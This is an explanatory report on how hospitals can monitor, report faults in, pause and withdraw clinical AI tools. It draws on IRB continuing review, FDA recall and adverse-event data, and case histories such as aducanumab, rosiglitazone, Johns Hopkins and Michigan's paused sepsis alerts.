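In continuing review, an IRB re-examines a study it has approved. The researcher reports how many people have joined, who has dropped out and what problems have arisen, and the board decides whether the risks are still acceptable. The Common Rule used to require this at least once a year for nearly all research that was not exempt. The revised rule, which took general effect in January 2019, ended the requirement for most studies that qualify for expedited review and for studies with only data analysis or follow-up from ordinary care remaining. A board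 can still ask for continuing review of these studies if it records its reasons.

The change freed boards from many forms that were unlikely to reveal a danger. An AI committee could likewise skip a full annual review of a tool that forecasts bed demand. But unlike a finished study, software can drift, so someone should still confirm once a year which version is running, who is responsible for it and whether staff use it as approved.

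Reports of individual events caused IRBs more trouble than annual reviews did. Sponsors of large trials often reported every serious event to the board at every participating hospital. If a trial at 50 hospitals produced 200 serious events, the boards could receive 10,000 reports in total. A typical report might say that a patient in another state had suffered a heart attack. The board often could not tell whether the patient had received the drug or a placebo, or how many heart attacks to expect among similar patients.

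The FDA responded in January 2009 with guidance that an event should be reported to the board as an unanticipated problem only if it was unexpected, serious and had implications for how the study was run, such as a need to change the protocol or consent form. One case can be enough if the harm is rare and strongly associated with drugs, as some severe skin reactions are. For most other events, the sponsor should analyse the cases together and send the board a summary that explains why they matter. The sponsor holds the data needed for this analysis, but it also has a financial reason to find that the events don't matter.

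A data monitoring committee can provide a more independent analysis. Its clinicians and statisticians are separate from the people running the trial, see the outcomes in each study group while the trial continues, and can advise the sponsor to stop it. In 1989 such a committee recommended stopping two drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors had expected them to save lives, but 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo.

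A hospital with 25 patients in each group would have expected about two deaths with the drugs and one without. Its doctors, or an IRB reading the reports one by one, could reasonably have blamed all three on heart disease.

An AI committee could copy this arrangement for a live pilot. Before a sepsis alert goes live on some wards, the committee would name a clinician and a statistician from outside the project to compare deaths and treatment delays on those wards with those on the other wards. It would also agree beforehand on how large a difference would lead the two reviewers to recommend stopping the pilot.

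### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is a manufacturer's correction or removal of a faulty product. For software, it may mean a repair or a warning while the product stays in use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA to the agency's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events.

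Of the 182 recalls, 43% occurred within a year of the device's clearance. This doesn't show that AI devices are recalled more often, because it measures only how early the recalls came. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation, nevertheless describes the figure as about twice the recall rate of other devices authorised under similar rules. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of AI devices had been recalled, a lower rate than for other devices cleared by the same route.

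The count of 182 events also overstates the number of separate faults. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device, so one fault that affected five products could count five times. A committee that wants to know how likely a newly cleared device is to be recalled should use their other estimate, that 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year and 8.2% within five years.

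Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This is consistent with requiring evidence before approval, but later work suggests the link is weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled.

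| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information on studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The raw figures show a threefold difference in recall between devices with and without a clinical study. The difference shrank after adjustment for other features, including hardware. For one typical device, the modelled risk of recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may explain part of their stronger result. A scanner with AI can be recalled for an electrical fault unrelated to its algorithm.

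Lee and colleagues also found much higher odds of recall among products of publicly traded companies, and suggested that investors push these companies to launch too early. Wider use of these products could also explain the difference, because more people would come across the faults.

A committee can't rely on such features to identify which products will fail. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports on high-risk therapeutic devices of all kinds approved over the past decade. More than a third had serious recalls, and no characteristic of the devices or their studies consistently predicted which would be recalled.

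Reports don't reliably give advance warning either. In Ren and colleagues' data, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in the FDA's database or safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. Some matches may have failed because product names differed, but a lack of reports or notices is still weak evidence of safety.

AI tools can also change without a recall. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies did not label as recalls. Such updates may be common, since *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received a new version. Hospitals should therefore check recall notices against a list of their own tools and versions, and confirm that they receive each repair. When Lee and colleagues finished their search, 108 of the 182 recall events were still unresolved.

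### AI entries in the federal device database

Federal rules require manufacturers, importers and health care facilities to report certain device problems to the FDA. Reporting is optional for individual clinicians and patients, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. More than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, the FDA's device database, come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

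Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. A home blood glucose monitor and a laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. The paper's text attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but the four largest product categories in its table account for only 82%. Either way, most AI devices had few reports or none. The two products with the most reports may have had more users or more conscientious manufacturers.

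None of the reports gave the location of the event, and about a third gave no date. Two were classed as deaths, but according to their accounts, the device was not responsible or nothing suggested that it was. Such entries could mislead a hospital that searches the database for deaths before buying a product.

Another analysis, summarised in Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, examined 266 reports on AI devices. Of these, 82% involved problems in acquiring the data the AI needed, while 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithm. About 16% involved harm to a patient, and mistakes in using the device were more common in these reports than in the rest. A hospital should therefore monitor data feeds and how staff use the device, as well as the model.

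Many device reports also arrive late. In a study of about 4.4 million reports on all kinds of devices, 71% met the 30-day deadline and 9.1% took more than 180 days, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

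Some entries are summary reports, in which a manufacturer groups several events together. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study of these reports. The FDA said it had ended one such programme in 2019, but it continued the practice through unpublished exemptions. Of the summary reports, 38% gave too little information about the device problem. Another 11% were wrongly marked as covering a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

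### Why staff miss AI errors

An AI error often looks like a clinician's error. Suppose a sepsis alert fails to flag a patient and the doctor starts antibiotics six hours late. Staff will probably report a "delayed diagnosis" without mentioning the missing alert. Incident reports can also attribute a human error to software. Babic and colleagues describe a heart scan that was analysed with the help of software and wrongly came back as negative. The report listed it as an injury involving the device, but the company traced the error to a human analyst.

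Patients and their families are often the first to notice harm. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a paper from Duke University, points out that patients and families usually cannot see the AI tools used in care. A patient may complain that her discharge letter lists the wrong illness without knowing that software drafted it.

Some faults appear only across many cases. A prediction that a patient has an 80% chance of a disease may be sound even if she turns out not to have it. Babic and colleagues give the example of 100 patients who all receive a prediction of 80%, when only 30 have the disease. The model is badly calibrated, but no single patient's record would show it. Staff may also stop looking at a useless tool without reporting it, since unhelpfulness is not usually reportable.

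Even a good report may omit which version of the software was running, and without that the hospital cannot tell whether a later update fixed the fault. The official categories don't help much either, because device naming systems have no AI-specific codes. Across all devices, openFDA, the agency's public data service, lists 11,850 uses of the code for a computer software problem in about four months of 2026, and 15,295 uses of a code meaning that no appropriate term was available.

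This system also does not cover the many AI tools that the FDA does not regulate. If an AI scribe invents a diagnosis, the hospital and the vendor may be the only ones who know, and the vendor may not tell its other customers.

### What a hospital reporting form should record

Duke Health added an AI flag to the incident system its staff already used, so they do not have to learn a second one. When someone flags an event, a clinical reviewer, a member of the AI governance team, and the tool's clinical and technical owners join the usual investigation. The reviewer records what happened, its severity, its root cause, the response, and the potential for harm, even if no harm occurred. Complaints that do not involve safety, such as an awkward screen, go into a separate log.

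Joyce and colleagues do not report how many events the flag has caught, and one of them works in Duke Health's AI governance programme. Their account therefore offers a useful design to copy but does not prove that the design works. The form below combines Duke's fields with others that would fill the gaps in federal reports.

| Who supplies it | What the form records |
|---|---|
| The person reporting | What happened, when and where; any harm; whether AI was involved ("yes", "possibly" or "don't know") |
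| The record system, automatically | Each AI tool that ran on the patient, its version, its inputs and output, and whether a clinician opened the result |
| The clinical reviewer | Severity, potential for harm, root cause, and whether the error lay in the data, the model, the display or the response |
| The tool's owner | The remedy, its date, and whether a later check showed that it worked |

The "don't know" answer matters because a simple flag works only if staff realise AI played a part. A reviewer should also read a sample of unflagged reports each month, especially those about delayed diagnoses and wrong entries in the record. The reporter's part should take no more than a couple of minutes, since a busy nurse will not look up a version number.

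### From reports to rates

Even complete reports cannot show how often a tool fails. The Reuters investigation describes TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery to which the manufacturer added AI in 2021. The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries during the roughly three years TruDi was on the market before the change. It received at least 100 in about four years afterwards, or around nine times as many per year. At least ten people were injured, and two patients who had strokes have sued. The current owner says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

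The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't settle the dispute. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would not have changed. Publicity or more diligent reporting by the manufacturer could also have raised the number. To judge the tool, a hospital would need the number of operations and a comparison with similar surgery done without the AI. The whole field has this problem, and *From model failure to system harm* notes that the literature contains no single estimate of AI-related harm based on how often people use the tools.

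A hospital is better placed than the FDA to fill this gap because its record system can count every use. Duke Health's dashboards show event counts by severity, tool and location, adjusted for a base such as the number of uses. But an adjusted count still depends on how readily staff report events. The table gives an invented example of two note-writing tools over three months.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
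|---|---|---|
| Visits | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Incident reports | 6 | 12 |
| Reports per 10,000 visits | 3 | 2 |
| Serious errors in a random sample of 200 notes | 1 (0.5%) | 10 (5%) |

Tool B has more incident reports than Tool A but fewer per visit. The random sample shows that Tool B makes serious errors far more often and that its users seldom report them. A committee that saw only the incident reports might restrict Tool A instead of Tool B.

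The committee should therefore receive a quarterly summary with all four rows for each higher-risk tool, not every individual report, as IRBs once did from trial sponsors. The FDA's 2009 test suggests which reports should not wait for the summary. A report should go to the chair at once if the tool plausibly contributed to serious harm, or to a new kind of error that could cause it. Examples would be one patient's data appearing in another patient's chart, or an alert that had stopped running on a whole ward.

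A hospital may see only one case of a fault that affects hundreds. Joyce and colleagues point to a registry at the American College of Radiology that automatically collects results from certain AI tools at participating organisations. The pooled data can reveal trends sooner than any one organisation could find them. They also suggest legal protection for hospitals that share reports, which may otherwise fear that a candid account will be used against them in court. Until such arrangements cover more tools, a hospital can require its vendors by contract to report serious faults found elsewhere, including the version affected and the number of sites using it.

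## Case histories of refusal, restriction and withdrawal

A warning about a drug, a study or an AI tool protects patients only if someone acts on it. In each of the five cases below, a hospital, a health system or a regulator acted, but they varied greatly in how quickly they did so and how good their evidence was.

| Case | Warning sign | Who acted | How quickly | What took its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
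| Aducanumab at Cleveland Clinic, 2021 | Doubtful evidence of benefit | A panel of the hospital's experts | About five weeks after FDA approval | Existing Alzheimer's care |
| Rosiglitazone in the VA, 2007 | Pooled trials suggested more heart attacks | A national medical panel | Four and a half months after an FDA alert | Usually a similar drug, sometimes nothing |
| Research at Johns Hopkins, 2001 | A healthy volunteer's death | The federal research regulator | About seven weeks after the death | Study treatment continued where participants needed it |
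| Sepsis alerts at Michigan, 2020 | Nurses complained of too many alerts | The hospital's AI committee | Three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 admission | Ordinary monitoring by staff |
| A virtual care navigator at Baptist Health, 2025 | Few users and poor advice | The health system | Not reported | Not reported |

These cases became public because somebody acted. Nobody writes up a faulty tool when the hospital hasn't noticed the fault, so the table cannot show how often hospitals stop faulty products in time or how long they usually take to do it.

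### Aducanumab: refusal before anyone depended on the drug

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, targets amyloid plaques, the protein deposits in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, halted a trial after an early analysis suggested the drug would not work. The company later reported that a high dose had slightly slowed mental decline in patients with mild disease, according to Advisory Board's *Cleveland Clinic, Mount Sinai won't administer controversial Alzheimer's drug* (2021). In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence while it gathers more. The drug cost $56,000 a year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Cleveland Clinic, Mount Sinai won't prescribe controversial Alzheimer's disease drug*.

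In July, Cleveland Clinic and Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, announced that they would not give aducanumab. Cleveland Clinic said that a multidisciplinary panel had reviewed the evidence and that the hospital would reconsider when more data arrived, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic, Mount Sinai say they won’t administer Aduhelm*. Its doctors could still prescribe the drug, but their patients had to receive it elsewhere. The Alzheimer's Association criticised the decision, according to Ideastream Public Media (2021). A fair objection is that people with a fatal disease and few options may reasonably accept a doubtful drug, and that a local refusal falls hardest on those who cannot travel.

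Refusing the drug was relatively easy because it was new. Cleveland Clinic did not have to withdraw a treatment that patients already relied on, retrain staff or find a substitute.

In February 2024 Biogen took Aduhelm off the market, citing financial concerns. It planned to end its trials in May and supply existing patients until November, according to a later update to *Some Hospitals Refuse to Offer Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm* (Chan, 2021). The hospitals' refusal was sound on the evidence available in July 2021, when the drug's benefit was uncertain and Cleveland Clinic also had safety concerns. The withdrawal does not prove that they were right, because a company can abandon an effective drug that loses money, and ending the trials made it harder to find out whether this one worked.

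### Rosiglitazone: restriction on a signal that later faded

The VA added the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) to its national formulary in November 2003, according to *Geographic Variation in Rosiglitazone Use Surrounding FDA Warnings*. In May 2007 Nissen and Wolski pooled 42 trials and found that patients taking it had 1.43 times the odds of a heart attack (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this drug class, also reports that in July 2007 an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased heart risk.

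The question was urgent for the VA because 95,539 veterans had a prescription for rosiglitazone on 1 April 2007, according to AJMC's *The Avandia Saga*. If 10 in every 1,000 of them would have had a heart attack over some period on other treatment, odds 1.43 times as high would raise that to about 14, or roughly 400 extra heart attacks in total. The confidence interval allowed for anything from about 30 to 900 extra heart attacks.

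The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) medical panel removed rosiglitazone (Avandia) from the formulary on 4 October 2007. The VA explained that doctors should generally try two older types of diabetes drug first, and that pioglitazone, a close relative of rosiglitazone, had shown a slightly but consistently lower risk of heart attack. It made pioglitazone the choice for new patients who needed this kind of drug, but kept it off the formulary, so doctors had to request it. The VA supplied rosiglitazone only to patients who already had a prescription, according to FDAnews' *VA Restricts Availability of GSK's Avandia*.

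Aspinall and colleagues (2013), in *FDA Warning and Removal of Rosiglitazone From VA National Formulary*, followed the veterans until June 2008 and found that blood sugar control may have worsened among those who stopped the drug. Doctors did not always prescribe a replacement.

The FDA later limited rosiglitazone to a few thousand patients in special programmes, then began easing the restrictions in November 2013. A large trial, which independent researchers at Duke had re-examined, showed no higher risk of heart attack or death than with standard diabetes drugs. The FDA concluded that these data did not confirm the 2007 signal of heart attack risk, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2014). The FDA (2015) removed the last special restrictions two years after it began easing them. AJMC's *FDA Lifts Avandia Restrictions,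 but Most Find Action Moot* reported that most experts expected the reversal to make little practical difference.

The VA's decision was still reasonable. It had a similar drug with an apparently better safety record, and rosiglitazone also carried a warning about heart failure. The strength of evidence needed to restrict a product depends partly on how good the alternative is. A committee that restricts an AI tool on an early signal should write down what evidence would restore it, because few people are likely to ask about restoring it once they are using something else.

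### Johns Hopkins: suspension of a whole research programme

In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, inhaled hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins. She died about a month later. The federal Office for Human Research Protections inspected the institution for three days in July, then suspended all of Johns Hopkins's federally supported research on people. The order affected 2,400 studies and at least 15,000 participants, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*.

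The Office for Human Research Protections (2001) found that neither the researchers nor the IRB had obtained published reports linking hexamethonium to lung damage. The lead researcher had searched the literature but missed reports from the 1950s. The board did not ask for animal data on the inhaled chemical, and did not know that the supplier had labelled it for laboratory use only. The consent form called hexamethonium a "medication" and did not say that inhaling it was experimental. Hopkins first replied that its board had considered the form adequate, according to Relias Media's *How Johns Hopkins University Medical Institutions responded*. Hopkins's internal investigation later concluded that the board should not have approved the form.

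The first of the three volunteers to inhale hexamethonium had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. The researchers did not promptly tell the board, and they exposed a second volunteer before the symptoms had cleared. If the approved plan had required the researchers to pause after any unexplained breathing problem and get the board's agreement before restarting, the board would have had a chance to stop the study before Roche, the third volunteer, took part.

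The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) also found that Hopkins's boards did not discuss most new studies at full meetings, even when the rules required it. Subcommittees did most of the work beforehand. The medical school's boards had no minutes yet for 18 of their last 21 meetings. Hopkins disputed the criticism of its review process, but OHRP replied that its staff had learned how little the full boards did only through interviews, records and recordings of meetings. They had read Hopkins's written policies without discovering the problem.

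Under the suspension, people already in studies could continue if it was in their best interests, but researchers had to stop enrolling anyone new except in rare cases. On 22 July, three days after the suspension, OHRP let properly reviewed studies resume. Other studies that needed full review had to wait for a board to approve them at a meeting. Hopkins agreed to add another board.

The rush to reopen studies led to more poor reviews. In October the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) criticised one board for approving cancer trials without an oncologist present, even though the chair had said they wished one were there. At another meeting, a member thought a consent form was inaccurate but did not want to delay the study to fix it. OHRP gave particular praise to the later reviews by the Bayview board, which had approved the fatal study. Its members may have learned from the death,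 but they also had good reason to expect close scrutiny.

### Michigan: sepsis alerts paused in the pandemic

In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital's clinical AI committee made the decision, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*.

The nurses' complaints matched what was happening elsewhere. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Patient numbers fell from 10,159 to 6,634 as hospitals cancelled planned surgery, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

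A drop in healthy patients can explain only part of this rise. Even if the count had lost only patients without alerts, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from new or sicker patients.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct. Many could have been correct, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But hospitals had designed their response to the alerts mainly for bacterial sepsis, so even a correct warning could prompt the wrong treatment. Nurses also had little time to answer alerts. The pause was therefore defensible even without proof that the model had become less accurate, although its accuracy was already poor before the pandemic.

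Michigan stopped the sepsis alerts but kept recording the scores. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) includes scores for admissions through December 2020. It also describes alerts at a score of six or higher as current practice, so the hospital apparently turned them back on. Recording scores during a pause is worth copying because it lets the committee test the tool before staff see its alerts again.

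### AI tools dropped in 2025 and 2026

Recent withdrawals have mostly involved poor value, weak performance or privacy rather than documented injuries. Baptist Health South Florida dropped an AI navigator that advised patients where to seek care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and 90% of the time it suggested urgent or emergency care when better options existed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ’25*.

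At that rate, the navigator sent fewer than 90 people a month to a higher level of care than they needed. Some of them probably lost time and money, but the opposite error would have been more dangerous. Even with so few users, a navigator that directed people with chest pain to wait for an appointment could do serious harm, and staff might not hear about it. The account comes from the health system's own digital chief and does not include patients' outcomes.

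*8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) also includes Baptist's navigator, along with cameras that Renown Health had used to help prevent falls. Patients ignored some of the tools in the article, and others became redundant when Epic offered something similar. Removing a redundant tool is the same kind of decision as a formulary committee removing one of two equivalent drugs from its list.

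Other tools never got past a pilot. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine ended a trial of AI for its cancer registry when accuracy stalled near 80%. If about one entry in five is wrong and nobody knows which, staff may have to check them all, which removes much of the benefit.

A privacy problem can justify faster action. One US healthcare organisation cut off access to an AI tool that advises on clinical decisions when it found that a doctor had put details from over 100 patients' records into it, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). Blocking access can prevent further disclosures from the organisation's own computers, but it does not retrieve information already disclosed.

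### How often committees remove products

National figures on how often hospital formularies delete drugs for safety or poor value are hard to find. The Department of Veterans Affairs newsletter *Ez Minutes* (2007) lists nine formulary decisions in its second-quarter issue: three additions, five refusals and one removal, of the asthma drug levalbuterol. The list gives no reasons, and nine decisions are too few to estimate a rate.

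UW Health's two retired AI models are also a poor guide to how committees handle failing tools, because both still worked. A low removal rate can mean that a committee chooses well or that it never rechecks the tools it has approved. Committees could help show which is true by publishing a yearly count of additions, refusals, restrictions and removals, with the reason for each.

### Why removal is harder than approval

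An applicant has to show that a product is worth using before it is approved, but after launch the burden of proof usually moves to whoever wants to stop it. For example, if Michigan Medicine's unanimity rule also applies to withdrawals, one member can block the withdrawal of a failing tool.

Staff also build their work around a tool. Doctors who rely on an AI scribe may book more visits, and managers may reassign the nurses who used to screen for sepsis. *To do or not to do*, a plan for a Swedish study of how health services abandon low-value practices, points out that political, economic and relational interests, as well as scientific evidence, affect these decisions. For example, a department head who championed a tool may see its removal as a personal failure.

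Contracts are another obstacle to withdrawal. FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled a billing tool before launch when it proved much harder to install than promised. After launch, a hospital may still owe several years of fees, and people may keep using a poor product rather than admit they wasted the money. Those fees should not affect the decision to withdraw a tool, because the hospital must pay them either way.

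Sometimes nobody is clearly responsible for a tool. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, a team reviewing its hospital's pop-up alerts had to recommend who should own them as well as how to repair them. An alert can keep running after its original sponsor has left because no one feels entitled to turn it off.

John Muir Health in California kept several disappointing AI pilots because the vendors were improving them in response to its feedback. This may turn out well, since new tools take time to work properly. But a vendor can keep promising improvements, so a pilot needs an agreed target and end date.

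People may also fear removing something useful. A doctor can more easily remember a patient whose sepsis an alert caught than the time nurses lost to false alarms. The rosiglitazone case shows that the fear is sometimes justified.

### A stopping plan agreed at approval

The best time to agree on a stopping rule is before launch, when nobody yet depends on the tool. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a paper on AI that reads tissue samples, recommends separate limits for triggering a warning and for stopping the tool, temporary suspension when safety is at risk, and a plan for returning to an earlier version. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* likewise advises agencies to decide in advance what would trigger retraining or suspension. Both are expert proposals and do not show that hospitals with such rules stop faulty tools sooner.

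For a sepsis alert, the plan could fit on one page:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Pause at once | The alert stops running on a ward, uses another patient's data or plausibly contributes to serious harm |
| Investigate within two days | The share of patients flagged rises by half, or several nurses report the same problem |
| People who can pause it | The tool's owner, the committee chair and the senior nurse on duty |
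| Fallback | Nurses screen patients with a short checklist every four hours |
| Restart | The committee approves it after staff find the cause and test the repair |
| End of approval | Twelve months after launch |

In the 24-hospital study, the share of patients flagged rose from 9% or 10% before the pandemic to 15% in the third week after the first case. A weekly check would have triggered an investigation by the end of that week, and Michigan paused its alerts within the following week. This comparison uses hindsight and combined figures, but it suggests that the nurses' complaints were almost as quick as a formal rule would have been, and a good plan should use both.

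#### Who can switch the tool off

A hospital must be able to stop a tool that may be harming patients without waiting for a monthly meeting. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) advises hospitals to give oversight groups real authority and have them meet often enough to keep up with AI. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that, before launching a tool, some health systems, including Parkview Health, now design a way to shut it off.

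Every tool should have a named owner, as *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* proposes for AI that hospitals build themselves. The owner should be able to pause the tool without anyone else's approval or proof that it is faulty. Because an owner who built or championed the tool may be slow to pause it, at least one other person with the same power should be available at any hour. Only the committee should be able to restart the tool after a serious event or remove it permanently.

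The IT department should also test whether it can turn off the alerts on one ward without disabling other parts of the record system, and how long this takes. If only the vendor can turn them off, the contract should set a deadline for doing so.

#### A fallback that staff have practised

A pause is safe only if staff know what to do without the tool. They can type their own notes when an AI scribe fails, but replacing software that reads mammograms is harder. A hospital that employs fewer radiologists because AI has reduced their workload might have nobody to do the extra reading if the software fails.

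Hospitals should therefore practise working without each higher-risk tool, perhaps for one shift a year on one ward. The exercise would show whether staff can find the checklist and how much extra time they need. When a sepsis alert system is turned off, someone should also review the patients with active alerts so that none are overlooked.

#### Approvals that lapse unless renewed

When an approval has an end date, the people who want to keep the tool must justify renewing it. The closest precedent is continuing review by IRBs. The tool's owner would report how many people use it, what errors have occurred, which version is running and whether a better option now exists. A shorter first deadline can reveal early on that a tool is falling short of expectations. At the hospital that reviewed its pop-up alerts, the people who proposed an alert had to report on its value within three months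 of launch.

A hospital with 60 AI tools would have five renewals a month if every approval lasted a year, which would leave little room for new requests in a 90-minute meeting. Renewing 20 higher-risk tools every year and 40 lower-risk ones every three years would reduce this to about 33 renewals a year, or fewer than three a month. Staff could handle most of the lower-risk renewals.

Committees should also spread the end dates across the year. Hopkins's boards had to review many studies at once after the suspension, and some members approved documents they had not properly read or did not think were accurate. An AI committee with 60 renewals due in December could easily do the same.

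A hospital should not lose a useful tool because someone forgot to submit a form. The owner could get a reminder three months before the deadline, and the chair could grant one 30-day extension. If the approval still lapsed, staff would switch to the fallback on a planned date, while the tool kept running with its output hidden from clinicians. No study appears to have tested expiring approvals for hospital AI, so a committee should record how many tools it removes this way and how often it later restores them.

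### The risk of stopping too soon

Stopping a sound tool can harm patients too, and a committee can weigh this risk against the risk of keeping a faulty one. Suppose that a faulty sepsis alert would delay treatment for six patients a week, because nurses distracted by false alarms miss other problems. Pausing a sound alert would delay treatment for two. If p is the chance that the alert is faulty, a pause does less harm when:

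6p > 2(1 − p), or p > 25%

The hospital should therefore pause the alert if it thinks the chance of a fault is more than 25%. If a well-practised fallback meant that a needless pause delayed one treatment every two weeks instead of two a week, the threshold would fall to about 8%.

These numbers are invented, and a real committee would have to estimate them roughly. They still help explain why the same warning might justify pausing an AI scribe but not software that a ward cannot replace.

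Hospitals can often take a less drastic step than full withdrawal. The VA kept supplying rosiglitazone to existing patients while steering new patients to another drug. A hospital using a sepsis alert could raise the score that triggers it, turn it off only on COVID-19 wards, or return to an earlier version. Each of these changes can cause its own errors, so staff should first test the change on recent records.

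Every pause also needs a date for the next decision. Repairing a broken data feed may take only two weeks, while a tool that has stopped working for a new group of patients could need several months of silent testing. If the committee cannot decide by that date, it should record why and set another, so that the pause does not become permanent through neglect.
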